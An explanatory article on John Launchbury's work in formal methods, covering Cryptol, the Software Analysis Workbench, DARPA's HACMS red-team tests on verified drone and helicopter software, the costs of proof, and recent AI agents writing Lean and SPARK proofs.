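# John Launchbury on formal methods, high-assurance software and the assurance of AI

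## Who is John Launchbury, and what does he mean by high-assurance software?

John Launchbury is a British and American computer scientist who argues that engineers should build critical software so that they can prove its key properties. He founded the company Galois in 1999, later directed a research office at DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, and is now Galois's chief scientist. He works in formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for specifying, designing and verifying software and hardware. High-assurance software comes with strong evidence, often including a machine-checked proof, that it has stated safety or security properties.

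### From functional languages to Galois and DARPA

Launchbury earned a first-class degree in mathematics at Oxford in 1985 and then a doctorate at Glasgow, and became known for his research on functional programming languages. In a purely functional language, a program consists of mathematical functions. The result of each depends only on its inputs, so a reader can reason about the program much as in algebra, replacing equals with equals. Launchbury contributed to the design of Haskell, the standard example of such a language, and in the 1990s he moved to the Oregon Graduate Institute, where he became a professor.

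Galois grew out of a consulting job. According to Galois, Launchbury and his university colleagues were modelling a programmable cryptography chip for the US National Security Agency, and showed that they could model the correctness of the algorithms running on it. A government contact then asked him for a domain-specific language for cryptography. Such a language is restricted to one kind of task, which makes its programs easier to check. Launchbury hesitated because university groups that tried to produce both a product and publishable research, he recalled, ended up with "neither great research nor a good product". He instead founded a company, whose first contract was to develop the language, Cryptol.

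In *A Business Case for Functional Programming*, Launchbury (2005) described how the young firm went into translating old programs for chip-testing machines, misread that market and had to reinvent itself, with information assurance as its mission.

In 2014 he went to DARPA as a programme manager. Galois announced in *John Launchbury to Join DARPA as Program Manager* that he would take over two existing programmes. Kathleen Fisher had managed one of them, HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), which rebuilt vehicle software using formal methods. He became director of DARPA's Information Innovation Office in 2015, gave talks there on the state of AI, and returned to Galois in 2017. In 2018 Galois launched Tangram Flex, which makes software tools for the computers inside aircraft, ships and cars. DARPA's 2022 speaker biography, *Dr. John Launchbury*, lists him as Tangram Flex's founder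 and chief technology officer.

### One line of arithmetic

Launchbury (2008), in *Software Development in Haskell*, asked for software built with "the same diligence and analysis as other engineers build bridges". He wanted the reasons for trusting a program to be in the program itself, where others can examine them, rather than in the process a team used to write it. In 2005 he had pointed out that even the top grade of the usual security-evaluation scheme did not require a formal analysis of the code that runs. He added that every other branch of engineering makes heavy use of mathematical models, and that software should use them more.

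Binary search is a very small piece of code that can show what such an analysis involves. It finds an entry in a sorted list by looking at the middle entry, discarding the half that cannot contain the target, and repeating. If lo and hi are the positions of the first and last remaining entries, the obvious formula for the position halfway between them is (lo + hi)/2, rounded down.

The formula is right for whole numbers, but a common kind of computer integer has 32 bits, including one for the sign, and cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. If lo is 1,500,000,000 and hi is 2,000,000,000, both fit, but their sum, 3,500,000,000, does not. In a language such as Java, the sum wraps round to −794,967,296. Half of that is −397,483,648, so the program tries to look up a list entry at that negative position instead of at 1,750,000,000.

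Experts missed this fault for decades. In *Extra, Extra*, Bloch (2006) reported that a program in Jon Bentley's textbook contained it, even though Bentley had proved the program correct and tested it. Bloch had also written the fault into Java's standard library, where it remained for about nine years before it broke someone's program.

One repair is to compute lo + (hi − lo)/2. Proving that it works first requires a specification, which is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do that someone can check the system against. Here, the specification could be that, given two 32-bit integers with 0 ≤ lo ≤ hi, the program must return (lo + hi)/2 rounded down and never produce an intermediate value that does not fit in a 32-bit integer. The proof then has three steps.

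1. Since lo is not negative and not larger than hi, the difference hi − lo lies between 0 and hi. So it fits.
2. Half of that difference, rounded down, lies between 0 and hi − lo. Adding it to lo gives a number between lo and hi, which also fits.
3. Since lo is a whole number, it makes no difference whether one adds it before or after rounding down. The result is therefore lo + (hi − lo)/2 rounded down, which is (lo + hi)/2 rounded down.

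This covers every permitted pair, more than two billion billion of them, without testing any. Formal verification does the same on a larger scale. It proves that a system, or a model of it, meets its specification in every case the assumptions allow. Software can do much of the proving. In *Documentation.SBV.Examples.BitPrecise.BrokenSearch*, Erkok gave both formulas to an automatic solver, which found a pair of numbers for which the first fails and proved the second correct.

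The proof assumes that 0 ≤ lo ≤ hi and doesn't apply when that condition fails. For example, with lo = −2,000,000,000 and hi = 2,000,000,000, the repaired formula overflows at the subtraction, while the original correctly gives 0. The assumption is safe in binary search because positions in a list are never negative. Bentley's proof relied on a worse assumption, that integers have no upper limit.

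The same line of code also shows the difference between memory safety and functional correctness, which people often confuse. Memory safety means that a program never reads or writes memory it should not. Functional correctness is stronger and means that the program does everything its full specification says, and nothing else. In C, the broken formula can make the program read memory outside the list, which violates memory safety. In Java, a built-in check stops the program with an error, so memory stays safe but the search still fails. A formula that always returned lo would also be memory-safe but functionally incorrect.

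A million tests could easily miss the fault, which appears only when lo + hi exceeds the limit. That takes a list of roughly a billion entries. If someone tests a million lists with at most a million entries each, the sum never exceeds two million and every test passes. Whether testing finds the fault depends largely on how the tester picks the inputs. Random pairs drawn from the whole permitted range and fed to the formula alone would trigger the overflow about half the time.

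### Cryptol and the Software Analysis Workbench

Random testing misses other faults as well, and these faults are serious in cryptographic code. Such code is also a good candidate for proof, because an encryption algorithm has a published definition and works on a fixed number of bits.

Cryptol lets an engineer write that definition as a program. SHA-1, a standard method for computing a short fingerprint of a file, has 80 rounds. Its published standard includes a function of three 32-bit words, x, y and z, that changes with the round. In rounds 0 to 19, the function takes each bit from y where x has a 1 and from z where x has a 0. In rounds 40 to 59, it sets each bit to the value that at least two of the three words have in that position. The Cryptol website prints the Cryptol version for comparison with the standard. This version has one line for each range of rounds and uses nearly the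 same notation, but an engineer can run it.

*Cryptol*, an early set of slides by Launchbury, Lewis and Nordin, sets out the principle behind the language, which is to specify what an algorithm computes once, separately from the versions that particular machines need. A user can then run the algorithm, produce a reference version or generate C code from that single specification. Writing the specification can also clarify how the algorithm works. For example, the original description of the cipher RC6, in terms of arrays and updates, makes one step look entirely symmetrical, but the Cryptol version shows that it is not. According to Galois, government cryptographers used Cryptol for this kind of study when choosing the Advanced Encryption Standard, which is now used worldwide.

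That left the code people deploy, which programmers write by hand in C or Java and tune for speed. Galois built the Software Analysis Workbench, or SAW, to compare such code with a specification. Dockins, Foltzer and colleagues explain the method in *Constructing Semantic Models of Programs with The Software Analysis Workbench*. SAW runs a program on symbols instead of numbers. Where the program branches, SAW follows both paths and merges the results into one logical formula that gives the output in terms of the input. It then uses a SAT solver, a program that searches for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true, to look for an input on which this formula and a second one for the specification give different outputs. The engineer gets back any input the solver finds, and if none exists, the code matches the specification on every input.

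Galois' tutorial *Example* applies this to a function that finds the lowest 1 in a 32-bit word. The plain version checks the bits one at a time. A faster version multiplies the word by a fixed constant and looks up the answer in a table, and hardly anyone could tell that it is right by reading it. SAW proves that the two versions give the same result for all 4.3 billion inputs. The tutorial also includes a version with a deliberate error, which returns 4 instead of 5 for only one input. SAW finds that input directly, while a million random tests would have about one chance in 4,300 of hitting it.

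Dockins and colleagues explain that SAW unrolls each loop completely, so its analysis may never finish if a loop's stopping condition is too complicated. SAW does well on cryptographic code largely because that code mostly repeats its steps a fixed number of times. But elliptic-curve algorithms, a newer family, were too complex to compare in one piece, so the engineers had to prove them equivalent part by part. In that work Galois found an exploitable arithmetic error in Bouncy Castle, a widely used Java library. From 2015 Galois worked with Amazon Web Services, and SAW then rechecked Amazon's cryptographic library whenever the code changed. Launchbury says the process was fully automatic 98% of the time.

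### From type systems to proof assistants

SAW is one of many tools that differ enormously in the effort they require and the strength of what they guarantee. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) places them on a rough graph of these two measures. Type systems, which are part of many programming languages, require the least effort. They reject code that misuses data, for instance by treating a name as a number, and they work on programs of any size but guarantee only simple properties. Interactive proof assistants are at the other end. An expert uses one to build a proof step by step while the computer checks each step. They can establish full functional correctness, but they require PhD-level expertise, and in 2017 they could handle programs of up to about 100,000 lines.

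Between these lie several other kinds of tool:

- model checkers, which explore the states a design can reach;
- sound static analysers, which examine code without running it and do not miss faults of the kind they look for;
- verified runtime monitors, which watch a running system and override it when it is about to break a stated limit;
- automatic theorem provers.

Facebook's analyser Infer is an example from the lower-effort end of the range. It checks a programmer's change in under ten minutes, within a code base of millions of lines, but it rules out only two kinds of fault: null-pointer exceptions (using a reference that refers to nothing) and resource leaks. So readers learn little from the claim that someone has "formally verified" a program unless they know which property was proved and under which assumptions. Fisher and colleagues also warn that the results apply only if the assumptions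 hold, and that the guarantee may be weaker than the user needs.

They also concede that proponents of formal methods had for decades promised software without exploitable bugs and had not delivered it. They give four reasons to think this had changed. The first is hardware, because proof tools often search very large spaces, and processors and memories grew exponentially from 1970 to 2000.

The second reason is automation. Engineers can turn many questions about a program into a SAT problem by giving each relevant bit of memory its own true-or-false variable. The two inputs to the midpoint formula need 64 variables, which have 2 to the power of 64 combinations, far too many to try one by one. No known method solves every SAT problem quickly, but good solvers can handle many that come up in practice. In 2011 Daniel Le Berre and colleagues took the winning solvers from a decade of competitions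 and ran them on the same machine and the same set of problems. The best solver of 2002 needed about 1,000 seconds to solve 80 of the problems, and the best of 2011 needed 40 seconds. Fisher and colleagues call this two orders of magnitude, but it is a factor of 25. Because the machine was the same throughout, the whole gain in this test came from better solvers. Outside the test, faster hardware multiplied that gain.

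Third, the tools had matured. Researchers once had to invent a tool before they could prove anything, but by 2017 they could download more than a dozen robust, properly documented ones. The fourth reason, which the three authors call more subjective, is that critical systems had become too complex to manage without such help. Engineers at Amazon Web Services turned to model checking because their systems could reach an astronomical number of states, and because at their scale a one-in-a-million event happens every second. This complexity is more a reason to want formal methods than a reason to think they work. The SAT figures are the strongest part of the argument, but they measure the speed of one component on competition problems, not the labour of verifying a real system.

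### Repairing systems instead of watching them

When Launchbury returned to Galois in 2017, he said he was rejoining "an organization that understands the critical need for trustworthy systems", and that industry and government were beginning to have the will to build them. Galois described his task as fundamentally improving the security of existing systems, not just checking them for malicious behaviour.

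The choice between the two matters because some attacks leave nothing for an observer to detect. Fisher and colleagues cite Heartbleed, a missing bounds check discovered in 2014 in the widely used cryptographic library OpenSSL. It let attackers read secret keys from other people's computers without leaving a trace, so the owners could not find out afterwards whether anyone had done it. Heartbleed was a memory-safety error, so code proven to be memory-safe could not have contained it. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that the argument covers only mistakes in the code, and not weak passwords, dishonest users or flawed hardware.

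The same paper advises engineers not to verify code that is already written, because they have to work out the intended properties from the code and because its programmers wrote it without a proof in mind. Improving an "existing" system therefore means rewriting its critical parts from scratch and protecting them from everything else on board. HACMS set out to do this with working vehicles.

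## What did HACMS build, and what happened when it was attacked?

HACMS ran from 2012 to 2017. Its two aircraft were a hobbyist's quadcopter and the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly itself but has room for two pilots. At the start, a Red Team of professional security testers took control of both. The programme's managers report that the testers could not do so again after the rebuild, although the Red Team still found weaknesses at the end.

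### Who did the work, and against what kind of attacker

Kathleen Fisher was the founding programme manager. Launchbury was then at Galois, a company he had founded and one of the contractors, and he co-wrote its 2014 report on the quadcopter's autopilot. He moved to DARPA that summer, after the first phase had ended, and became the second manager of the programme, which was still paying Galois. Raymond Richards was the third manager.

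According to Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*, the project page of the Australian group behind seL4, the aircraft work cost 18 million US dollars over four and a half years. The partners divided it up as follows:

- Galois designed new programming languages and used them to write the autopilot.
- The Australian group, part of NICTA and later of Data61, supplied the operating systems. One was seL4, a small operating-system core that the group had proved functionally correct.
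- Rockwell Collins led the team and built tools for checking the overall design with the University of Minnesota.
- Boeing supplied the helicopter, and its own engineers did most of the rebuilding on it.

Draper Laboratory, the testing firm Assured Information Security and Oxford University made up the Red Team. A separate group of builders applied the same ideas to a ground robot and a military truck.

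Fisher and colleagues write that the builders had to defend against attackers who knew everything about the system, including all its source code, but could not physically touch it. The programme concentrated on remote attacks because one attacker can launch them against many vehicles at once. It also assumed that the hardware worked correctly. In *DARPA's HACMS Program*, Fisher, the founding manager, adds that the Red Team took part in design meetings, so the builders could not rely on secrecy.

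*A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) sets out two further assumptions for the aircraft. An authorised operator may give any order, even one that destroys the aircraft, so the software only has to distinguish authorised orders from all others. The software also cannot guarantee that an order arrives, since anyone can jam a radio.

### Ivory and Tower

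Pike (2016), in *Hints for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical System Design*, explains why Galois began with the programming language. Researchers had earlier taken full control of a car through each of its remote connections, and one fault, the buffer overflow, kept recurring. In a buffer overflow, a program runs past the end of a list and reads or overwrites memory that belongs to something else. Nearly all vehicle software is in C or its relative C++, and C leaves it to the programmer to prevent such overflows.

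Galois's answer was Ivory, a domain-specific language built inside Haskell. An engineer writes in Ivory, and a compiler translates the program into a restricted kind of C. Hickey, Pike and colleagues, in *Building Embedded Systems with Embedded DSLs*, the report that Launchbury co-wrote, explain how the restrictions exclude several common errors:

- Every array has a fixed length, and the type of an index into it carries that length. An index for a ten-entry array can only be a number from 0 to 9, so the program cannot reach an eleventh entry.
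- A reference always refers to something. The compiler also rejects a function that returns a reference to temporary memory, which would be gone by the time anyone used it.
- Ivory has no arithmetic on memory addresses, which C programmers can use to reach any location, by accident or otherwise.
- A conversion between number types must preserve every possible value, or else the engineer must supply a default for the values that do not fit.

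Pike mentions an unpiloted aircraft whose programmers assumed that no flight plan would exceed a small number of waypoints. The assumption was reasonable, but no code checked it, and a longer plan overflowed the list. The first rule prevents this sort of mistake.

Ivory treats arithmetic overflow, the fault in the binary-search example, differently. The compiler inserts a check into the C code rather than proving that a sum will fit, and engineers can use the check in testing or give it to an analysis tool. In *Programming Languages for High-Assurance Autonomous Vehicles*, Pike, Hickey and colleagues counted just under 2,500 automatic checks in the autopilot, most of them for overflow or division by zero. Ivory gave them memory safety but not functional correctness, and they acknowledged that they still wrote logical bugs and were far from having a formal specification of what an autopilot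 should do.

An autopilot also runs many tasks at once, such as reading the sensors, decrypting messages and setting the motors. At first the Galois engineers had to write the code connecting these tasks by hand in C, and so lost the protection Ivory gave them. To avoid this, they built a second language, Tower, on top of Ivory. The engineer lists the tasks and the channels between them, and Tower generates the connecting code. The finished autopilot, SMACCMPilot, had 30 tasks and 47 channels. Because these connections are fixed before take-off, an engineer can check properties of the whole network, such as whether every outgoing radio message passes through encryption first.

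Hickey and colleagues put the effort at about 14 engineer-months for the languages and 22 for the autopilot. The engineers wrote about 13,000 lines of Ivory and Tower, and a program generated another 10,000 lines of Ivory for packing and unpacking radio messages. The compiler turned these into 48,000 lines of C. It repeats code that a person would write once, and Pike and colleagues estimated that a hand-written version would need about 25,000 lines. One large piece was still not written in Ivory in 2014, a 10,000-line C++ library that combined the sensor readings to work out the aircraft's motion. Galois had taken it from an open-source project and planned to replace it.

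Fisher and colleagues give a higher figure, approximately 80,000 lines of "high-assurance code" at the end of the first phase, but don't explain how they counted. Their figure is for the whole aircraft, while the 48,000 lines are only the C generated for the autopilot. The larger count may therefore include the operating system and connecting code from other partners' tools, though the operating system had only about 4,000 lines. They may have counted both the Ivory source and the C generated from it, which would bring the total to about 75,000, but this is a guess. The 80,000 lines were not all proved functionally correct.

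### Checking the design and keeping its parts separate

Engineers can still connect safe components in an unsafe way. Tower therefore also produces a model of the system in AADL, a standard language for describing the parts of a computer system and the links between them. Two tools check such models.

AGREE uses a contract for each component that states what the component assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees. It tries to prove the guarantee for the whole system from the contracts of its parts, without analyzing their internals. If the proof fails, AGREE gives the engineer a scenario in which the guarantee breaks. Cofer and colleagues used it for the helicopter's communication protocol, which allows several ground stations to hold different levels of control. The aircraft must never act on a message from a station whose level is too low. The proof depends on the contracts of the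 smallest components, which engineers have to establish separately, sometimes only by testing.

Resolute, the other tool, organises arguments that are harder to reduce to a single formula. One claim was that the aircraft executes only unmodified commands from the ground station. The claim holds only if the encryption is sound and every route to the part that executes commands passes through the part that decrypts them. Resolute checks the routes by tracing them through the model, and checks them again when the design changes.

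These results are worth little if the real software has connections that the model lacks. Preventing that is the job of seL4. It gives each component its own memory and a set of permissions, and its proofs establish that no component can gain permissions beyond the stated policy, or change or read another's data without permission. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2018), in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, show how the later version of the quadcopter used this:

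1. The aircraft has two computers. The mission computer communicates with the ground, and the flight computer controls the motors.
2. On the mission computer, the camera software and the Wi-Fi run on an ordinary, unverified copy of Linux inside a sealed partition.
3. A single component holds the encryption keys and checks incoming orders. Only this component can send messages towards the flight computer.
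4. Linux can pass messages to that component but cannot see or alter its memory.

So if seL4 keeps the parts separate and the checking component works correctly, an attacker who controls all of Linux still cannot steal the keys or steer the aircraft, and no one has to prove anything about Linux. This protection also depends on the encryption being strong and correctly implemented.

### The first break-in and the rebuilt quadcopter

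The Red Team began with six weeks of unrestricted access to the original vehicles and found serious vulnerabilities in all of them. It took over the quadcopter in flight and locked out the operator. According to DARPA's *HACMS*, a case study of the programme, Boeing's engineers had been confident the helicopter was immune to attack. Cofer and colleagues report that the Red Team compromised it within an hour. Klein and colleagues add that the team could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere.

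Three phases of 18 months followed, each ending with a new Red Team assessment. In the first, the builders replaced most of the quadcopter's software. The new version could stabilise itself and hold its height and direction, but it had only about 80% of the original's navigation between GPS waypoints. The builders proved three properties of the whole system:

1. The quadcopter is memory-safe.
2. It discards any message that is malformed or not authenticated.
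3. Any authenticated, well-formed message that reaches the quadcopter is eventually acted on by the motor controller.

The third property sets no deadline and does not cover messages that jamming keeps from arriving. The first is hard to reconcile with the C++ library that Hickey and colleagues said was still in the autopilot in 2014, since Ivory's guarantees do not cover code written in another language. Fisher and colleagues do not mention the library. Cofer and colleagues report that Ivory code later estimated the aircraft's motion, so the gap seems to have closed by the end of the programme.

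The Red Team again had six weeks and all the source code, but this time it could not break in over the radio. A DARPA testing expert called the quadcopter probably "the most secure UAV on the planet". Pike wrote more cautiously that the testers had looked for vulnerabilities and "Mostly, they did not" find any. The Red Team's final report, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), mentions many additional vulnerabilities found through the end-of-phase assessments and regular contact with the builders, who then removed them. So an assessment could find real faults even when the testers failed to take over the aircraft.

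### An attacker already on board

Designers can rarely replace all the software on a vehicle, so in the second phase the builders deliberately put unverified camera software on the quadcopter. They added a separate mission computer to make the quadcopter resemble the helicopter, and ran the camera software in that computer's Linux partition. They then gave the Red Team full administrator rights over the partition, as if an earlier attack had already succeeded.

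After six weeks the testers had not broken in remotely, escaped the partition, or disrupted either vehicle from inside it. In one test they attacked from the Linux partition while the quadcopter was flying. They destroyed the camera application, but every function needed for flight kept working. The helicopter also flew with the new software in this phase, 18 months earlier than planned, and its safety pilot noticed no difference in handling.

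Fisher and colleagues call the method behind this a "cyber-retrofit". They compare it with protecting an old building against earthquakes by raising it, rebuilding the foundations and reattaching the original parts. Klein and colleagues credit Launchbury with the phrase "seismic security retrofit" and describe how the method worked on the helicopter's mission computer, which originally ran one large program on Linux.

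The engineers first put the whole program, unchanged, into a single partition on top of seL4. This made nothing safer, but it let them split the program into several partitions with narrow channels between them. Next they rewrote the most important parts, including communications and encryption, to run directly on seL4 without Linux, and left the camera software as it was. Finally, they assessed what an attacker could do from each part of the system. An attacker in the camera partition could at worst send false data, which the mission software checks before using.

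The retrofit fits the advice of Fisher and colleagues not to verify existing code, because it limits the damage the old camera software can do without proving anything about that software. This approach works best when the property that matters depends on which components can communicate. Klein and colleagues expect diminishing returns when the property depends on the behaviour of many large components.

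### The helicopter and its geofence

In the third phase, Boeing's engineers rewrote the helicopter flight computer's input and output code and the outer loops of its controls in Ivory. They kept VxWorks, a commercial operating system without a correctness proof, because the hardware required it. Cofer and colleagues considered this acceptable because the mission computer, running seL4, stood between the flight computer and the outside world.

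Both aircraft also received a geofence, a runtime monitor that overrides other software when the aircraft is about to leave a permitted area, whether because of an attacker or an ordinary bug. Fisher and colleagues report that the builders proved the helicopter's geofence functionally correct as well as memory-safe, and that seL4 protected it from tampering.

The final demonstration went beyond the original threat model by including people with physical access. In one scenario, a maintenance worker plugged an infected device into the helicopter. In the other, the camera arrived from its supplier with malicious software already installed. McKenna (2017) reports in *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* that on the older software, the infected device disabled the camera guiding the aircraft, and the crew had to abandon the mission. On the rebuilt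 helicopter, the infection stayed in the data-logging software. The malicious camera also failed to reroute the helicopter into forbidden airspace.

### Which aircraft came under attack in flight?

Accounts of the in-flight attacks differ. DARPA says the Red Team attacked the helicopter in the air with two test pilots on board, and that the programme was confident enough "to risk the lives of those two pilots". Fisher and colleagues describe an in-flight attack on the quadcopter, but they report the helicopter's flights and security tests without saying that any attack on it took place in the air.

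Cofer and colleagues (2018) report flights in which the quadcopter and the helicopter came under cyber-attack. Klein and colleagues (2018) date the helicopter attack to February 2017, when the helicopter took off from a Boeing site in Mesa, Arizona, and flew its course while under attack from both the camera software and an infected USB stick. The quadcopter attack that Fisher and colleagues describe took place in the second phase, which ended in 2015.

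Both 2018 papers refer to one safety pilot, not the two pilots in DARPA's account. Klein and colleagues say that aviation rules required this pilot, who never touched the controls. DARPA may have merged two flights, since it also reports the pilots saying that the helicopter handled as before, a remark Fisher and colleagues attribute to the safety pilot on the earlier flight. The danger was real but smaller than DARPA's wording suggests, because a safety pilot can switch off the autonomous functions and take over, as Cofer and colleagues note.

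### What the Red Team still found

DARPA says that no one has yet hacked the system, and Galois' *HACMS Receives Prestigious DARPA “Game Changer” Award* calls the technology "hack-proof". The Red Team at Draper Laboratory reached a weaker conclusion. It found "an unprecedented level of security" against many important kinds of attack, but vulnerabilities remained in the final vehicles.

Some weaknesses came from specifications that did not match what people wanted. One of the aircraft violated its geofence for this reason, though the report does not say which aircraft. An attacker could make a ground vehicle hit obstacles because its specification relied on a poor model of how quickly it could slow down. Other weaknesses were in communications, much of which the programme had ruled out of scope early on. The testers also found that engineers who were not experts in the tools could overestimate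 the tools' guarantees and so build something insecure.

The proved properties held up much better. In the final vehicle assessment, quoted by Cofer and colleagues, the Red Team reported no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or isolation failures in the formally verified components it examined. This is good evidence for the particular guarantees the builders aimed at, but the geofence violation shows that a program can satisfy its specification and still do the wrong thing.

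DARPA later let outsiders try to take over the quadcopter at the DEF CON security conference in 2021. In Air Force Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*, Richards reports that no one succeeded. The aircraft stayed on the ground during the test, with flight disabled.

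## What does proof cost, and what does it leave uncovered?

Until recently, proving a program functionally correct took far more work than writing it. For seL4, the operating-system core that isolated software components from one another on the HACMS vehicles, the proof took five to ten times as long as the design and coding, depending on whether one counts work on tools. Launchbury and his HACMS colleagues therefore advised engineers to prove only the parts that matter most. AI has since greatly reduced the work of proving programs correct, but every proof still depends on its assumptions and on a specification that someone has to get right.

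### Choosing the parts that protect the rest

Fisher and colleagues doubted that anyone would ever prove all software functionally correct and thought most software didn't need it. They recommended starting with programs that other programs rely on for protection. The proofs about seL4, for example, let the HACMS builders leave the old camera software unchanged. They also listed compilers, file systems, web browsers, cryptographic algorithms and sandboxes, which confine untrusted code. By 2017 researchers had verified at least one program of each kind, though often with limited features.

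Because they warn against verifying finished code, they also advise engineers to write the code and the proof together, choosing code that is easy to reason about. Engineers should also test the code before trying to prove anything, because no one can prove a faulty program correct and tests find the obvious faults with less effort.

### What seL4 and CompCert cost

DARPA funded HACMS partly because two verified systems already existed. One was seL4. The other was CompCert, a compiler for the C language that Xavier Leroy wrote and proved correct at the French institute INRIA. A compiler translates source code into machine instructions. Fisher and colleagues compare the two with several research prototypes, including these:

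| System | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Person-years | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 10,000 | 480,000 | 13 | 227 processor cycles to pass a message, against 206 for an unverified rival |
| CompCert | 42,000 with proof | (included) | 3 | Its output runs 12% slower than that of a common compiler at a standard setting |
| certiKOS, which runs several operating systems on one machine | 2,000 | 18,500 | 1 | Less than a twofold slowdown on most tests |
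| RockSalt, a checker for a browser sandbox | 100 | 10,000 | Under 2 | Faster than Google's own checker |

Of the 13 person-years for seL4, two went to design and coding and 11 to the proof. The team spent another nine improving its tools. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives 20 person-years for the proof, which matches the 11 and the nine combined. He gives only 200,000 lines of proof because both figures date from 2009. The team later proved further properties, so the 13 person-years may not cover all 480,000 lines.

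CompCert took less than a quarter of the time. Fisher and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, a compiler's correctness is easy to state, since the machine code must behave as the source program does, and nobody has found a similarly short way to state what an operating-system core must do. Second, CompCert works in more than ten separate passes, each with its own proof, while the parts of a core like seL4 are hard to treat separately.

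These figures give a rough idea of how much effort HACMS avoided by proving less. At seL4's rate, verifying the 48,000 lines of C in the quadcopter's autopilot would take about 62 person-years. Galois spent about three on the autopilot and its languages together, but for a much weaker property, memory safety. The comparison is only illustrative, because the programs differ and other reasonable assumptions change the estimate a lot. A compiler generated the 48,000 lines, and the 25,000 that a person might have written would take about 33 person-years at the same rate. At certiKOS's rate, the full 48,000 would take 24.

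### Assumptions, and the limits of the HACMS tests

CompCert also shows that a verified compiler can have bugs in the parts its proof does not cover. In 2011 John Regehr and colleagues reported 325 bugs in various C compilers, including CompCert, which they had found by feeding the compilers randomly generated programs. Some of CompCert's bugs were in its front end, the part that first reads the source code, which Leroy had not yet verified. Others were in its model of the hardware, which the proof assumed was correct. After about six years of processor time, Regehr's team had found none of the errors in the verified middle of CompCert that it had found in every other compiler.

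The HACMS attacks tested both the code and the assumptions behind the proofs, but only for a limited time, so a failed attack is evidence of security but doesn't prove it. If a skilled team needs a year on average to find a weakness, it will miss that weakness about nine times in ten in a six-week search.

The tests also cannot show how much of the improvement came from formal methods. According to Fisher and colleagues, the original quadcopter had no security at all. The builders gave it a new processor, an operating system, authenticated messages and a way to detect floods of radio traffic, and later a second computer. Authentication alone might have stopped the first break-in, even if it had been written in ordinary code. To isolate the effect of proof, someone would have had to attack a second quadcopter with the same design but conventionally written software, and no account of HACMS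 describes such a test. The attack from inside the Linux partition comes closest, because it directly targeted the separation that seL4's proofs guarantee, but an unproved system might also have withstood six weeks of attack.

DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* goes well beyond this evidence when it says that a proof of what software does and doesn't do "implies someone cannot hack it". Fisher was more careful on the podcast Cognitive Revolution's *The Great Security Update*, where she said that total security should not be the goal and compared most current software to a house with its doors and windows open. Byron Cook of Amazon added on the same podcast that a proof about a program usually assumes a correct processor, and a proof about the processor would still assume some physics.

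### Why adoption stayed small

Fisher and colleagues list four practical obstacles besides violated assumptions, and have an answer to each:

- **Expertise.** A 2006 study put the number of formal-methods experts worldwide at under 5,000. The authors reply that universities had begun to teach proof assistants to undergraduates.
- **Effort.** They reply that the cost matters only in comparison with the cost of flaws. Makers of aircraft software already pay for heavy certification and could redirect some of that money. Proof might also become a good investment if companies had to pay for the damage their bugs cause, which society has traditionally not demanded.
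- **Speed.** Verified programs usually run somewhat slower. Programmers speed up code by adding special cases, each of which needs more proof, so researchers tend to stop once a program is fast enough.
- **Time to market.** Here the authors largely concede the point. They expect full proof to remain too expensive for products such as web entertainment, and recommend lighter tools like Facebook's Infer.

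One of Launchbury's colleagues at Galois found customers even harder to persuade. *What Works (and Doesn't) Selling Formal Methods* reports that most sales talks end without a suitable project. Customers have often already budgeted for some bugs, and a proof provides little value until the main theorem is finished. Costs are also hard to predict. Galois proved part of Amazon's cryptographic library correct for fixed key sizes, and extending the result to any key size took nearly as much work again. Those proofs came with 30 or 40 caveats. The colleague has seen such caveats dropped as engineers report to executives and the press office, until the company announces that its system has no bugs.

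DARPA reports that it has applied the HACMS tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. Fisher and colleagues describe the early versions of this work as studies. Each produced a report on which tools could help, but only some included a working demonstration, so the systems DARPA lists may not have gone into service with proved software. DARPA also acknowledges that, until recently, complexity kept verified software from wide use in the defence industry, and that the tools are still less polished than ordinary ones. Its PROVERS programme is developing tools for engineers who are not proof experts.

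Industry has adopted proof mostly for the kinds of program on the 2017 list. Firefox and the Linux kernel use HACL*, a verified cryptographic library, and Apple found a defect while verifying its code for two new encryption standards. Amazon has verified Cedar, which decides who may do what in a computer system. Brookings' *Formal methods as a path toward better cybersecurity*, written about five years after the helicopter test, described full verification as still far from routine use by the average developer. But Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, considers formal verification mainstream and credits AI.

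### AI agents as proof writers

In 2025 a Galois researcher had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, translate an old paper about concurrent programs into Lean, a widely used proof assistant. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that the agent got about halfway through the plan and produced 2,535 lines, of which 1,232 were proof. The researcher wrote almost no Lean but thought the work had probably taken longer than doing it by hand. Occasionally the agent got a concept wrong and built on the mistake without triggering an error, and these mistakes took a long time to untangle.

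By mid-2026, AI agents were greatly reducing the human work needed to produce proven software. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had agents from OpenAI and Anthropic write security software in SPARK, a language designed for proof. The software includes encryption algorithms and the protocols behind secure web connections. It has 77,700 lines, a small part of which people wrote. The prover verified all 49,280 proof obligations, which are small statements such as "this index is within range". The human supervisor gave general directions and reviewed the results but wrote no code or proofs for the agents.

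Philipp could compare human working time for one encryption scheme, FrodoKEM. A junior developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 working hours, for a similar program and proof, while the agent needed six hours of supervision. That is a factor of 40, or about 20 after counting time spent on review and preparing the agent's instructions. Philipp calls this single comparison illustrative. It also covers only proofs that the program has no run-time errors, such as overflows and reads outside a list. The project proved functional correctness for some components, including the AES cipher, but not for FrodoKEM or any of the communication protocols.

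A programmer's blog post, ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026), describes a smaller case with stronger properties. Several AI models proved that a table used in data decompression always has the right structure, each in about 20 minutes on a $20 monthly subscription. They had to rewrite some of the code to make the proof easier, much as Fisher and colleagues would have advised. The system in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark drawn from seL4. The seL4 team had already decided which theorems to prove, so the result does not imply 77.6% less work on a new kernel.

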